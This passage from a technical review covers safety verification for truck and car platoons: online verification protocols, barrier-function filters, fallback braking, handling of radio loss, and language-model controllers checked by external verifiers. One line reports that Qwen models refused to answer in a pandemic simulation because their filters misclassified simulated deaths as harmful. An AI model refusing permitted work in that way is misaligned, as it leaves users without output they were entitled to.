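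The formula compares only the final positions, so it can give an unsafe result when the follower has the better brakes. Suppose both vehicles travel at 25 m/s, the follower can brake at 8 m/s² and the predecessor at 4 m/s², and the delay is half a second. The formula gives a safe gap of −25.6 m because the follower stops much sooner. But the predecessor starts braking first, so the gap shrinks by 1 m before their speeds match after one second. If the check replaced negative results with the 1 m minimum, the vehicles would still touch. The check has to find the smallest gap over the whole manoeuvre, either with a separate formula for this case or by stepping through the braking in a simulation.

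### A platooning protocol with a proof

In *Provably Correct Safety Protocol for Cooperative Platooning*, Mair and Althoff (2023) turned this reasoning into a check that runs while the vehicle drives, known as online verification. The protocol works with any cooperative cruise controller. Each vehicle's controller proposes an acceleration for the next planning period (0.1 seconds in the tests), and the protocol applies it only if it passes the check.

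Under their strict definition, a vehicle is safe behind another if at least one acceleration plan keeps its front behind the other's rear at every future moment, however the vehicle ahead accelerates or brakes and whatever disturbances occur within known bounds. The same plan must work in all these cases. Having a different good response for each case is not enough if the follower would have to guess in advance which one it will face.

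To test a proposed acceleration, the protocol simulates the vehicle applying it for one planning period and then braking fully until it stops. In the simulation, every vehicle ahead brakes fully from the start. The proposal passes if the vehicle never reaches any of them, stops within the range of its sensors, and stops short of any collision that vehicles ahead have reported. If the next proposal fails, the vehicle can still carry out the full braking that the previous test covered, though a gentler fallback controller usually takes over first. The proof is by induction over planning steps, starting with the vehicle at rest, when it can trivially stop.

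The simulation advances in small time steps, and a collision could happen between two of them. To keep the proof valid, Mair and Althoff compare the follower's position at the end of each step with the predecessor's position at the start of that step. They also account for measurement uncertainty by using the furthest position the follower could have reached and the shortest distance the predecessor could have covered.

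Hills change how hard a truck can brake, because gravity adds to the force from its brakes, tyres and air resistance when it climbs and subtracts from that force when it descends. On the steepest slopes in the tests, about 6%, gravity changes the deceleration by 0.59 m/s². Ignoring air resistance, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² on the flat manages only 4.4 m/s² downhill, and needs about 71 m to stop from 25 m/s instead of 62.5 m. The slope also changes along the road, so a vehicle slightly further ahead may slow at a different rate. Mair and Althoff prove that the extreme starting values still lead to the extreme final positions, provided the planned acceleration never increases over time. Braking plans of the form "this acceleration, then full braking" meet that condition, so the protocol has to simulate only the extreme cases.

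The required gap depends heavily on the information the follower has about its predecessor's brakes. Without this information, the protocol assumes that the vehicle ahead could brake at 12 m/s². By the safe-gap formula, a truck that brakes at 5 m/s² and travels at 25 m/s would need about 39 m, ignoring slopes, drag and measurement error. If its predecessor reports by radio that it can brake at no more than 6 m/s², 13 m is enough. If an agreement between the trucks limits both to braking at 5 m/s², the distance falls to 2.5 m plus a margin for the uncertainties.

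Such an agreement is safe only if no vehicle changes its braking limit too early. Before a vehicle raises its limit, it must send a request to the vehicle behind, which confirms once its gap is large enough. Before a vehicle lowers its limit, it must verify that it would still be safe behind its own predecessor. The proof allows for messages that arrive late, out of order or not at all. In each case the old limit stays in force, so the follower never underestimates how hard its predecessor may brake.

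A vehicle that hits something stops faster than any brake could stop it, so the vehicles behind need a radio warning of an imminent collision. The protocol requires a vehicle to react to a warning it has received, but the warning may not arrive. The guarantee against pile-ups therefore depends more on the radio than the guarantee against running into a braking predecessor does.

### Barrier functions

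A control barrier function offers a way to check an action without simulating the whole stop. It assigns each state a number, h, which is zero or more in the states that count as safe. The check then limits how quickly h may fall. In a simple version,

next h ≥ (1 − κ·Δt) × present h

If κ·Δt is 0.1, a vehicle may lose at most a tenth of its remaining margin at each step. With 10 m of margin it can lose 1 m, and with 1 m it can lose only 10 cm, so the margin never drops below zero. Mathematicians call a set of states forward invariant if a system that starts in the set can never leave it. A safety filter built on this idea makes the smallest change to the main controller's proposed acceleration that satisfies this limit.

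Hammerl, Seshadri and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Operationally Efficient Longitudinal Control of Autonomous Truck Platoons*, designed such a filter for trucks. With their parameters, the margin is

h = gap − 5 m − 0.6 s × own speed − (closing speed)² / (2 × 5 m/s²)

where the last term applies only if the follower is the faster vehicle. Two trucks at 25 m/s with a gap of 30 m have a margin of 10 m. Truck brakes respond gradually, so a new command does not change the acceleration at once. The filter therefore uses a condition on how fast the margin's rate of change is itself changing:

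h″ + k₁·h′ + k₂·h ≥ 0

Here h′ is the rate at which h changes and h″ is the rate at which h′ changes. The filter solves this for the commanded acceleration, then moves the controller's command to the nearest value that satisfies both the result and the truck's physical limits.

Hammerl and colleagues say this guarantees collision avoidance, but their published argument does not prove it. A barrier function is valid only if every safe state offers at least one permitted action that meets the condition. They do not prove this property, which is the counterpart of recursive feasibility, and it fails when the predecessor brakes hard. For example, a truck might be travelling at 25 m/s, 30 m behind one at 15 m/s. The margin is exactly zero, so the state still counts as safe. If the truck ahead now brakes at 5 m/s², it stops after 22.5 m. The follower has 52.5 m in which to stop but needs 62.5 m,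 even if it brakes just as hard at the same instant. The closing-speed term covers a predecessor that holds its speed, and the extra 0.6 seconds of distance is not always enough to cover one that brakes.

The formulas also contain what look like errors. As printed, the condition sets a lower limit on the follower's acceleration, and that limit rises as the margin shrinks, so a truck that was too close would have to speed up. Differentiating h gives an upper limit instead. The text sets both k₁ and k₂ to 4, while the parameter table gives 2 and 4. With 4 and 4, a margin that satisfies the condition settles towards zero without crossing it, unless it was initially shrinking too fast. With 2 and 4, it can cross zero. The simulation code may well use the correct versions, but a reader cannot reconstruct the guarantee from the paper.

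In the simulations, the filter worked in one test and failed in another. When the leader of four trucks braked hard from 25 m/s, no trucks collided under any of three controllers, although the smallest margin was 1 cm with two of them. When the leader of eight trucks accelerated from 18 to 25 m/s, a controller that reacted only to the gap produced growing oscillations, even though it had the same safety filter as the others. The margin fell to −57 m, and Hammerl and colleagues report collisions from the seventh truck onwards. A filter with a valid safety proof would have prevented these collisions however bad the controller was.

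Machine learning can supply the barrier function when nobody can write down a suitable one. In *Neural Cooperative Reach-While-Avoid Certificates for Interconnected Systems*, Zhou, Wu and Yang (2026) train a neural network as the barrier, then use verification software to search for states that violate the condition. They add each violation to the training data. The proof comes from the verification step, so it does not depend on trusting the network. Their condition allows for errors in the vehicle model, and they tested the method on simulated platoons.

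### What the guarantees assume

| | Mair and Althoff | Hammerl and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Sensing | Each measurement comes with an interval that contains the true value | Gap and speeds are known, with no allowance for error |
| Actuators | Known braking limits, and commands take effect at once to within 0.1 m/s² | Braking of 5 m/s², reached gradually with a time constant of 0.4 s |
| Messages | Needed for short gaps and collision warnings; a lost message leaves the old braking limits in force | The predecessor's speed and commanded acceleration must arrive; no rule for lost messages |
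| Vehicle ahead | May brake fully at any time, except just after cutting in | May approach its braking limit without warning, but the margin does not always cover this |

The first of these assumptions is easy to satisfy in a simulation. Mair and Althoff drew random measurement errors and cut off any outside the intervals, so their tests could not show what happens when a sensor is worse than its specification. Their treatment of the brakes is also optimistic for a heavy truck. A lag of 0.4 seconds, as used by Hammerl and colleagues, adds almost 10 m to the stopping distance from 25 m/s. The protocol could allow for this by assuming a larger disturbance or a longer delay, but the gaps would then have to be larger.

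Vehicles that cut in from another lane are another exception. A driver who pulls into a 13 m gap and immediately brakes hard can make a collision unavoidable for any controller. The protocol assumes that such a vehicle brakes no harder than 1 m/s² for the first four seconds, and drops the assumption as soon as it detects harder braking. It therefore guarantees only that the platoon vehicle will not cause a collision, so one could still happen.

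### Language models with an external verifier

Neither method depends on how the controller arrived at its proposal. A language model could replace the controller in Mair and Althoff's protocol without changing the proof, as long as the verifier takes the gaps and speeds from the sensors and not from the model's answer. Researchers have tried similar arrangements with language models since 2023, mostly outside platooning.

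*Empowering Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models* (Wang, Jiao and colleagues, 2023) describes an early feasibility check. OpenAI's GPT-4 chose a lane for a car on a simulated three-lane motorway. A conventional planner then looked for a path in that lane that the car could physically follow and that stayed clear of the predicted positions of other cars. If no such path existed, the software reported to GPT-4 that its choice was infeasible and requested another. If every choice failed, the car stayed in its lane and braked.

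The car had no collisions in five trials of 300 control steps. An earlier system, whose safety check was a simple rule, collided in four of its five trials, and the other ended early because a call to the language model failed. Five trials is a small sample, and the two systems differed in more than their safety checks. The improvement probably came more from the planner, which modelled the car's motion, than from the feedback that GPT-4 received.

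Wang and colleagues say safety is guaranteed because the predicted position intervals always contain the other cars' true positions. That assumption is necessary but not sufficient, because the planner's constraints cover a fixed number of steps and don't require the car to be able to stop safely afterwards. A feasible path at one step therefore doesn't guarantee one at the next, and there is no separate proof that the emergency braking is safe.

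*Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Choi, Pant and colleagues, March 2026) describes a more formal approach. A language model translates a person's instructions into signal temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "always stay out of this area" or "reach that point within 30 seconds". A separate program splits the result into simpler requirements and, for each one, calculates all the starting states from which the vehicle could meet it despite disturbances. If the vehicle's actual starting state is not among them, the program rejects the mission and returns the failed requirement to the language model.

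One test shows why the language model should not decide whether a mission is feasible. A school bus had to visit three places between 8:30 and 9:00, but one was unreachable because the school zone was closed until 9:00. GPT-4o said the mission was possible, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called it challenging but potentially feasible. The external program correctly rejected all three models' translations. This was a single mission, and current models might well answer correctly. Even then, a correct answer on one mission would be little evidence that a model will be right about the next, whereas engineers can inspect the calculation behind the program's answer.

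The program can also make mistakes because it tests each requirement separately. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that two requirements can each be achievable alone but not together. A vehicle in a platoon could face this problem if it had to brake hard to protect the gap ahead and gently to protect the gap behind. A check that considered each gap separately would find an acceptable action for each and could miss that no single action satisfies both.

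Du and Chan (2026) surveyed language models in networked and physical control systems in *Large Language Models in the Loop*. Among methods for coordinating several machines, they conclude that only a language model combined with a certified safety filter has "a real safety guarantee today". The model proposes actions, and the filter is responsible for safety. They add that the guarantees weaken as the model gets closer to the controls, so a model that sets accelerations directly would have the weakest guarantees unless a filter checks its output.

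Their conclusion rests more on the logic of the proofs than on experience on the road. Their examples are mostly drone swarms, and "certified" covers a range of methods. One example uses a potential field, which pushes drones apart as they approach each other. This is useful, but it guarantees safety only if someone proves that the push is always strong enough given the drones' speed and thrust. The truck filter shows that a barrier function needs the same scrutiny.

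### Valid format and physical safety

Software that uses language models almost always checks the format of the answer. It may confirm that the reply contains a number between −2.5 and +2.5 and names the right vehicle. These checks are worthwhile because the controller has to be able to read the reply. But +2.0 and −2.0 would both pass, and only one of them may be safe. Mohammad and colleagues checked only the format in their merging experiment, where one model collided in a quarter of its trials.

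In Choi and colleagues' bus mission, GPT-4o gave the obstacle boundaries in the exact format requested, but the boundaries were wrong. One obstacle extended from 1 to 4 on one axis and from 3 to 5 on the other, but GPT-4o gave these ranges as 1 to 3 and 4 to 5. It also shrank the other two obstacles. A verifier that used these boundaries could approve a route through an obstacle even though every later step of its proof was correct. A platoon's verifier should therefore take the minimum gap and the braking limits from a fixed configuration, never from the language model's output.

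A proposal can satisfy a driving rule and still be infeasible. In a second experiment, Wang and colleagues required at least three seconds to collision before GPT-4 could begin a lane change. In one case, the times to the cars in front and behind were 3.6 and 4.1 seconds, so the proposal passed this rule. It also passed a check that the manoeuvre followed the permitted sequence, but the planner then found no feasible path for the car. Time to collision is the gap divided by the closing speed, so it is infinite for two vehicles travelling at the same speed, even if they are 1 m apart, and it does not account for how hard either vehicle can brake.

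### How retries find the checker's mistakes

When a check rejects an action, MACRO-LLM asks the model for another until it proposes a valid one or reaches a maximum number of attempts. Retries take time, and if the check can mistakenly pass an unsafe action, they also increase the risk that one gets through.

If ten candidates are all unsafe and the check wrongly passes each one independently with a probability of 5%, it rejects all ten with a probability of 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. In the other 40% of cases, at least one unsafe action gets through. Reducing the error rate to 0.5% lowers the probability of such a failure to about 5%, which is still about ten times the risk with a single unsafe candidate.

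Retries do the most harm in the situations where safety matters most. If a check passes every safe action and 5% of unsafe ones, and half of the candidates are safe, about 5% of the accepted actions are unsafe. If only one candidate in twenty is safe, as might happen when a vehicle is already too close, that share rises to about 49%, even though the check's error rates are unchanged.

The calculation assumes that the errors are independent, which is doubtful when the same language model proposes actions and evaluates them. A model that confuses the vehicle in front with the one behind may wrongly classify a gap as growing and propose accelerating into it. It is likely to repeat the mistake in the rollout and approve the action, and asking it again does not help if the mistake persists.

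If errors occurred together but still averaged 5%, the chance of at least one false acceptance in ten attempts would be lower than 40%, and could be as low as 5%. The greater problem is that the 5% rate may no longer apply. For example, a model might misread 50 of 1,000 situations, each time proposing an unsafe action and approving it. In the other 950, it might propose ten unsafe actions and reject them all. It would have misread only 5% of the situations but approved 50 of its 60 unsafe proposals, or 83%. Testing the same model as a checker on actions from another source could give a much lower rate of false acceptance. Chen and colleagues do not report how often MACRO-LLM approves unsafe proposals.

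If the model receives the reason for a rejection, it can correct the action, as intended, or it can change its assumptions until the rollout looks acceptable, for example by predicting that the predecessor will speed up. An external verifier prevents the second response because the model cannot alter the equations or the sensor readings. The verifier may still have blind spots, and a model that keeps retrying will eventually find some of them, so a platoon controller needs a limit on retries and a safe action to take when it reaches that limit.

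That limit matters in practice. Du and Chan report that systems that alternate between a language model and an external validator often run out of attempts or time before they produce a valid plan.

### The price of caution

A check can also reject too much. The simplest safe controller would never let the vehicles form a platoon, and a strict check can come close to that by requiring gaps so large that the trucks have almost no reason to platoon. In the drag model that Hammerl and colleagues use, a following truck's effective drag area is about 10% lower at a gap of 13 m than when it drives alone. The reduction is only about 1% at 39 m, the gap that Mair and Althoff's protocol needs when nothing is known about the predecessor's brakes.

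Conservative logic can also rule out missions that the vehicle could complete. To simplify its calculations, Choi and colleagues' program can replace "do not enter this area until you have reached the goal" with "never enter this area, and reach the goal". The change is safe because any plan that meets the second instruction also meets the first. But if the only route to a later destination runs through that area, the program will reject the mission.

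The evidence from driving is limited but more encouraging, because it shows that frequent intervention need not mean harsh braking or large gaps. In one of Mair and Althoff's simulations, two trucks followed a vehicle that eventually braked as hard as it could. The protocol often rejected the commands proposed by the rear truck's controller, which is unsurprising because the controller aimed for a time gap of 0.3 seconds (7.5 m at 25 m/s) and that truck had weaker brakes than the one ahead. However, most of the replacement commands called for less than 1 m/s² of braking, and nobody collided. In a mixed platoon of three trucks and two cars, the vehicles agreed on a common braking limit after about five seconds. They then drove much closer together and remained safe when the leader braked fully.

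In the motorway study by Wang and colleagues, the verified system averaged 34.3 m/s, compared with 25.0 m/s for the system that kept colliding. The verified system was faster partly because its planner explicitly maximised distance travelled, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the check. It does show that a car with a strict check can still make good progress.

A safety layer can still disturb traffic. *Sustained Heterogeneity* (2026) simulated vehicles on a ring road that all started at the same speed and spacing, with a language model adjusting each one's target speed. Small differences between these adjustments eroded the gaps between vehicles, and the safety layer, a conventional car-following formula, amplified those differences into traffic-wide instability.

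Some caution is avoidable because it comes from missing information. In the example above, sharing braking limits reduced the required gap from 39 m to 13 m without weakening the proof. Zhou and colleagues similarly argue that learned controllers may be overly conservative if their certificates ignore how neighbouring vehicles cooperate. In their method, the rate at which a vehicle's safety margin may shrink depends on its neighbours' margins as well as its own. Other caution is needed because of physical uncertainty that no message can remove, such as a patch of ice or a worn brake. Removing the allowance for this uncertainty shortens the required gap, but safety is then no longer guaranteed.

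## What is a conservative fallback action in a platoon?

A conservative fallback action is what a vehicle does when the safety check rejects every action the language model proposes. Without a new command, the vehicle keeps its speed or its last acceleration, which may be what the check has just rejected. The fallback has to be ready before the vehicle needs it and safer than the alternatives. The second requirement is hard to meet because braking to avoid the vehicle ahead can increase the risk of being hit from behind.

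### After ten failed attempts

MACRO-LLM gives the language model ten attempts to find an action that passes. Chen and colleagues give three conflicting descriptions of what happens after the tenth failure. According to the appendix text, the system returns the highest-scoring candidate that meets the constraints for the immediate step, even if its rollout breaks them later. The prompt's instruction is to "output the best proposal found", with no definition of "best". In the pseudocode, the system selects the rejected candidate with the highest estimated score, regardless of which constraint it broke or how soon. Only the code would show which version the experiments used.

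The difference matters in the earlier example, where a follower brakes from 25 m/s behind a predecessor that holds 15 m/s. After 2.5 seconds at the 2.5 m/s² limit, the gap is 2.81 m and the closing speed is 3.75 m/s. If the 1 m minimum gap applies to both steps of the rollout, even full braking first fails the check at this point, because the gap would be 0.31 m one second later. The table compares three actions for the next half second, assuming the follower brakes fully afterwards.

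| Action for the next half second | Gap after it (m) | Closing speed after it (m/s) | Closing speed at contact (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake at 2.5 m/s² | 1.25 | 2.50 | 0 (the vehicles just touch) |
| Brake at 0.5 m/s² | 1.00 | 3.50 | 2.7 |
| Hold speed | 0.94 | 3.75 | 3.1 |

Holding speed breaks the 1 m limit immediately, so the appendix text rules it out, but the prompt and the pseudocode do not. This is the only step at which the appendix text provides protection, and the protection is weak because braking at 0.5 m/s² also satisfies the limit for the next step. The system could return that action if it had the higher score, and the vehicles would then collide at 2.7 m/s instead of barely touching. Half a second later, even full braking breaks the limit immediately, so no candidate qualifies, and the appendix text gives no instruction for that case.

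The score may also favour the wrong candidates. In the pseudocode, a candidate's score adds up the estimated rewards for its predicted steps. A rollout ends as soon as it breaks a constraint, so a candidate that fails early has fewer rewards to add up. Chen and colleagues do not give the language model's reward formula. If the rewards are penalties, as the negative rewards of their trained comparison controllers suggest, a candidate that fails at the first step could score higher than one that fails at the second.

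A safe action may still exist after ten failures. Under the prompt, the model must propose "a more conservative action" after each failure, and the pseudocode changes the action "slightly". If the model starts by holding speed and adds 0.1 m/s² of braking each time, its tenth candidate brakes at only 0.9 m/s². It would need steps of about 0.28 m/s² to reach the braking limit. Requiring one of the ten candidates to be full braking would ensure that the strongest braking is tested, with almost no extra computation, but the published prompt has no such rule.

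All ten attempts take place within a single answer from the language model, and no outside program counts them or confirms that the model tested each one. The surrounding software checks the answer's format and queries the model again up to three times if the format is wrong. In the pandemic simulation, models from the Qwen family often refused to reply because their safety filters misclassified the simulated deaths as harmful content. The system then had to discard the step and retry, and a moving vehicle cannot wait for that.

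The action the model returns then goes into the negotiation, where each vehicle can average its own proposal with its neighbours' recommendations and the trend among vehicles further away. If a vehicle gives its own proposal half the weight and the other terms average zero, full braking of 2.5 m/s² becomes 1.25 m/s². The model runs another rollout on the average, but this rollout has the same weaknesses as the first. The published output format has no field that marks a proposal as having failed the check, so a neighbour cannot reliably tell an emergency proposal from an ordinary one. Emergency actions should therefore bypass the averaging.

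### Conservative towards the front or the rear

The prompt does not define what makes an action more conservative. The model must label the urgency of its decision as normal, warning or urgent, but none of these labels has a required response.

Chen and colleagues' use of "conservative" shows the ambiguity. As described earlier, vehicle 2 eased its braking after vehicle 1 unexpectedly slowed, and they call this "a conservative correction". The correction came from the Introspector, a part of MACRO-LLM that reviews the previous step when the reward has fallen and revises the vehicle's strategy, and not from the ten attempts. Here "conservative" means avoiding a large reaction, whereas protecting the gap ahead would mean braking harder.

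The change was small. Braking 0.23 m/s² less leaves the gap about 12 cm shorter after one second and 1.8 m shorter after four. The problem is that a model told to be more conservative can reasonably follow either meaning, and the two meanings change the acceleration in opposite directions.

Even when everyone agrees to put safety first, stopping the front truck quickly can conflict with preventing a collision from behind. Suppose two trucks travel at 25 m/s, 10 m apart, and the rear truck brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of half a second. If the front truck brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 52 m. The rear truck needs 75 m but has only 62 m, so it hits the front truck after 2.7 seconds at a relative speed of 5.2 m/s (19 km/h). If the front truck brakes at 4 m/s² instead, the gap never falls below 7.5 m, but the front truck takes 78 m to stop, 26 m more than with harder braking.

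On an empty road, the gentler braking is clearly safer. With a stationary obstacle 60 m ahead, the front truck has to brake at 5.2 m/s² or more to stop in time, but braking above 4.8 m/s² causes a collision from behind, so no constant braking rate avoids both collisions. The earlier mistake was letting the rear truck follow at 10 m when it needed about 23 m to be safe behind a truck that can brake at 6 m/s².

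Platoon engineers make each vehicle responsible for keeping a safe gap to its predecessor. The predecessor may then brake as hard as its limit allows without considering what is behind it, so "more conservative" means more braking. Mair and Althoff's protocol uses this division of responsibility. Once two neighbouring vehicles confirm to each other that they both run the protocol, the rear one tests its actions only against its direct predecessor, because the predecessor runs the same test against the vehicle ahead of it.

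MACRO-LLM has no such arrangement, so neither hard nor gentle braking has a guaranteed outcome. In the eight-vehicle task, full braking would still be a good default near the target state, because all the vehicles have the same braking limit and the 20 m gap leaves ample room for one that starts braking a step late. With trucks of different weights and shorter gaps, full braking could cause the collision in the example above.

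### Gentle braking first, full braking in reserve

Mair and Althoff's protocol has a fallback with two levels. When a proposed acceleration fails verification, a fallback controller uses binary search to look for the highest acceleration that passes. It repeatedly tests the midpoint between a value that passes and one that fails, each time keeping the half that contains the boundary. Seven tests narrow a range of 6 m/s² to less than 0.05 m/s². The search can run alongside the ordinary cruise controller. It can stop at any time because the best value found so far has already passed verification, unlike the best proposal MACRO-LLM has found after ten failures.

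If the search finds nothing, the vehicle falls back on full braking, which the previous check already covered.

The protocol runs ten times a second, so it usually catches a shortfall in the gap while it is still small. For example, a truck that can brake at 5 m/s² might be following one that can brake at 6 m/s², with both travelling at 25 m/s. Ignoring slopes, drag and measurement errors, the rear truck needs a gap of 12.9 m to hold its speed safely for another tenth of a second. If the gap is 12.4 m, braking at about 1 m/s² for that tenth of a second is enough to pass the check. The truck needs its full 5 m/s² immediately only when the gap has shrunk to 10.4 m.

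This explains why the protocol could intervene so often in the two-truck simulation described earlier and still brake gently most of the time. But a single simulated run provides little evidence of how often a fallback works.

Even the reserve manoeuvre can be insufficient if another vehicle cuts in or a collision warning arrives from further ahead. The vehicle then still brakes fully and sends the predicted position of the collision to the vehicles behind. This warning indicates that the normal guarantee has lapsed and lets the followers start braking before their own sensors detect the danger. The vehicle withdraws the warning if it becomes safe again.

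### Opening the gap when the radio fails

A platoon can also need a fallback when the proposed action is sound but the data it depends on is lost. ACC works without radio data, so it reacts later than CACC and needs a larger gap. If ACC takes over as soon as the radio fails, the existing gap will be too short.

For example, suppose a vehicle slows from 100 to 30 km/h and its follower brakes just as hard but later. The gap between them shrinks by 19.4 m for each second of delay. Some CACC controllers hold a 5 m gap at 100 km/h, in which case the vehicles collide if the delay exceeds 0.26 seconds. With a 35 m gap, the follower can brake up to 1.8 seconds late without a collision.

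Segata, Lo Cigno and colleagues, in *Multi-Technology Cooperative Driving*, designed a fallback called SafeSwitch that widens the gap between vehicles while some communication still works. Each vehicle has three independent links: a vehicle version of Wi-Fi, a cellular link, and light signals between neighbours. It sends ten messages a second, each on all three links. If a message arrives on one link but not another, the receiver knows the second link lost it. A link counts as failed when fewer than 80% of its last ten messages arrive (60% for the light signals), and as recovered only after staying above that level for ten seconds.

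The number of working links determines both the controller and the gap. In the tests with several failures, Segata and colleagues used these settings:

| Working links | Controller | Target gap at 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | PATH, a CACC that needs data from the leader and the predecessor | 5 m |
| 2 | Ploeg, a CACC that needs data from the predecessor only | 15.9 m |
| 1 | Ploeg, with a longer time gap | 35.3 m |
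| 0 | ACC | 35.3 m |

When a link fails, the vehicle stays under cooperative control through the remaining links while its target gap gradually grows. It switches to the next controller only after reaching the new gap. A vehicle with one working link already aims for the gap that ACC needs. If it has had time to reach that gap, losing the last link makes little difference to its safety.

Segata and colleagues compared SafeSwitch in simulation with the simpler design of switching straight to ACC. Eight cars drove at 100 km/h, and in some runs a vehicle ahead of them braked at 7 m/s² to 30 km/h soon after communication failed. In the runs without this braking, both designs avoided collisions, but SafeSwitch changed speed far more smoothly. In the runs with it, switching straight to ACC led to a collision whether one car or all of them had lost communication, while SafeSwitch avoided a collision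 in both cases.

The collisions depended partly on how the ACC was tuned. It gave little weight to errors in the gap, which kept its braking comfortable after a switch but made it slow to react to the emergency. A more aggressive ACC might have prevented some of the collisions, but it would have braked harshly every time a link failed. Segata and colleagues also describe an approach from earlier research that replaces the missing radio data with a radar-based estimate of the predecessor's acceleration. This dampens oscillations better than simply switching to ACC, but the platoon remains slightly string-unstable at short time gaps.

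SafeSwitch had its own stability problem. When the same link failed for every vehicle, braking grew towards the tail because each vehicle tried to fall back from a predecessor that was itself slowing down. If seven followers each increase their gap from 5 to 35.3 m, the last one has to drop 212 m further behind the leader. In the emergency test, the vehicle in front braked at 7 m/s² and the hardest-braking follower reached about 8 m/s². The simulated cars could brake at up to 9 m/s², so followers in a longer platoon might have needed to brake harder than they could. Segata and colleagues suggest that the vehicles could use the remaining links to coordinate how they open their gaps.

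A fallback can cause another failure. In a test with more realistic radio losses, the platoon drove around a 3.2 km circuit with interference near one end. The last vehicle dropped back because its Wi-Fi and cellular links were losing messages. The larger gap was safer, but it also made the vehicle's light signals less reliable, and beyond about 20 m they stopped working. Having lost one of its remaining links, the vehicle had to drop back still further.

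The design also relies on the links failing one after another. Two failures a second apart caused no collision, even with emergency braking. Segata and colleagues acknowledge that three failures at almost the same moment would make the vehicle switch directly to ACC, the design that led to collisions. They treat a complete failure of the communication electronics as outside the scope of their work, like an engine or brake failure.

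MACRO-LLM's vehicles negotiate by radio, but Chen and colleagues assume that the network stays connected throughout each negotiation, so they describe no fallback for lost messages. At the target state of 15 m/s and 20 m gaps, the vehicles would already have the right spacing to switch to the ACC in Segata and colleagues' simulation, which aims for a gap of 1.2 seconds plus 2 m. At higher speeds, they would need to widen their gaps first. In the original Slow-down scenario, the platoon starts at 22.5 to 37.5 m/s with gaps of 20 m, while the same ACC would require 29 to 47 m.

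### Removing a faulty truck

A truck that loses its forward sensors cannot fall back on ACC, because ACC needs those sensors. *Emergency Escape Manoeuvre of a Faulty Truck in a Platoon Formation* (Christodoulou, 2021) presents a way for such a truck to leave the platoon. In the simulations, the middle truck of three can no longer measure the distance to the leader. It reports the fault by radio, gets the leader's permission to leave, then steers onto the hard shoulder and parks while the others drive on.

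The faulty truck follows a pre-planned path, about 110 m long, that moves it 3 m sideways from the middle of its lane to the middle of the shoulder. It starts braking at around 3.5 m/s² while still in the lane. The design keeps sideways acceleration below 4.9 m/s² so that the truck does not roll over. Each truck's controller responds to both its neighbours, so the leader and the rear truck slow down too. This keeps the rear truck from hitting the faulty one and prevents a large gap from opening between the two that remain.

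By the time the faulty truck clears the lane, about three seconds after the failure, the two healthy trucks are further apart than platooning requires. The time gap between them was about 1.2 seconds before the fault, because the middle truck kept 0.6 seconds on either side, and at 90 km/h it grew to a maximum of 1.74 seconds. The rear truck then accelerates as hard as it can while the leader holds its speed. Once the gap falls to 0.8 seconds, the normal controller takes over and brings it to 0.6 seconds. When the trucks returned to their original speed, the worst overshoot was about 3.5%, or 0.02 seconds. It was larger when they started slowly and then accelerated towards 90 km/h, but they still did not collide.

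These results assume that the platoon is already in the lane next to the shoulder, the shoulder is free, there is no other traffic, and the radio works perfectly. The escape path also has a fixed shape and length, so the truck could not shorten it to avoid a parked car. Christodoulou presents the work as a proof of principle and recommends a planner that keeps recalculating the path during the drive.

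### When stopping is the greater risk

A truck that has stopped in a motorway lane is an obstacle, so a standstill is not always the safest state, although the proof of Mair and Althoff's protocol starts from a vehicle at rest. Engineers therefore use the term "minimal risk condition" for a state in which the remaining risk is as low as circumstances allow. That state varies widely among the single-vehicle fallbacks in Christodoulou's review. Some designs stop at once, some park at the roadside, and one keeps the vehicle moving until it has left a dangerous stretch of road.

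The last vehicle in a platoon is especially at risk of being hit from behind, because the driver following it has not agreed to any rules about gaps or braking. Suppose a car follows the last truck at 25 m/s with a gap of 25 m, and its driver takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². If the truck brakes at 5 m/s² until it stops, the car is 2 m short of the distance it needs to stop and hits the truck. If the truck brakes at 2 m/s², the gap shrinks by only 3.4 m. When nothing is blocking the road ahead, the gentler braking is safer for both vehicles.

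A language-model controller's checks can fail when there is no danger. The model may return an unreadable answer, refuse to answer, or confuse the vehicle in front with the one behind and reject ten sound actions. Full braking would then create a hazard. If the sensors show an ample gap, a better fallback is to switch to an ordinary cruise controller, run its command through an external check, and brake fully only if that command fails too. Chen and colleagues propose a conventional controller that overrides the plan between the language model's decisions, and the same controller could take over when the model produces nothing usable.

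Sensor faults also limit a truck's ability to keep driving. Christodoulou designed a second procedure for a truck that cannot park immediately. The faulty truck follows a virtual leader, a simulated copy of the real one that starts with its position, speed and acceleration at the moment of failure. In tests, the platoon slowed from 80 km/h to 75, 70 or 65 km/h before the truck left. The final speeds of the real and virtual leaders differed by at most 0.017, apparently in metres per second. A difference of that size would change the gap by about a metre a minute.

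The virtual leader is accurate only while the real leader behaves as predicted. At 65 km/h, a time gap of 0.6 seconds is 10.8 m. If the real leader brakes at 3.5 m/s² for two seconds and the virtual leader does not, the gap shrinks by 7 m while the faulty truck still calculates that it is unchanged. Christodoulou therefore treats the virtual leader as a way to gain a little time before the truck parks. Since he assumes that the radio still works, the real leader could keep broadcasting its position and speed to correct the virtual one, and the truck could ask for a larger gap over the same link.

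## Can the checks run fast enough?

Mair and Althoff's protocol completes a check ten times a second. In MACRO-LLM, the check is part of the language model's answer, which takes about six seconds to arrive, so something else has to keep the vehicle safe in the meantime.

### How slow the language model is

Chen and colleagues report that each call to GPT-4o over the internet takes 5.99 seconds. In that time a vehicle at 15 m/s covers about 90 m. Each vehicle makes about 837 calls in a 60-second run of 120 steps, or about seven per step. A vehicle needs one call to make a proposal, two more for each round of negotiation in which it disagrees with a neighbour, and two when it reviews its strategy after a fall in reward. Most of these calls cannot overlap, because each round starts from the neighbours' latest proposals. A decision that covers half a second of driving therefore takes about 42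 seconds.

Chen and colleagues do not say whether the simulator waits for the answers, but it must, because 837 calls at 5.99 seconds each take about 84 minutes, even if all eight vehicles query their models in parallel. *Towards Natural Language Communication for Cooperative Autonomous Driving via Self-Play* (Cui, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes simulated cars that send each other messages in English. Its published algorithm also moves the traffic forward only after every car's model has answered.

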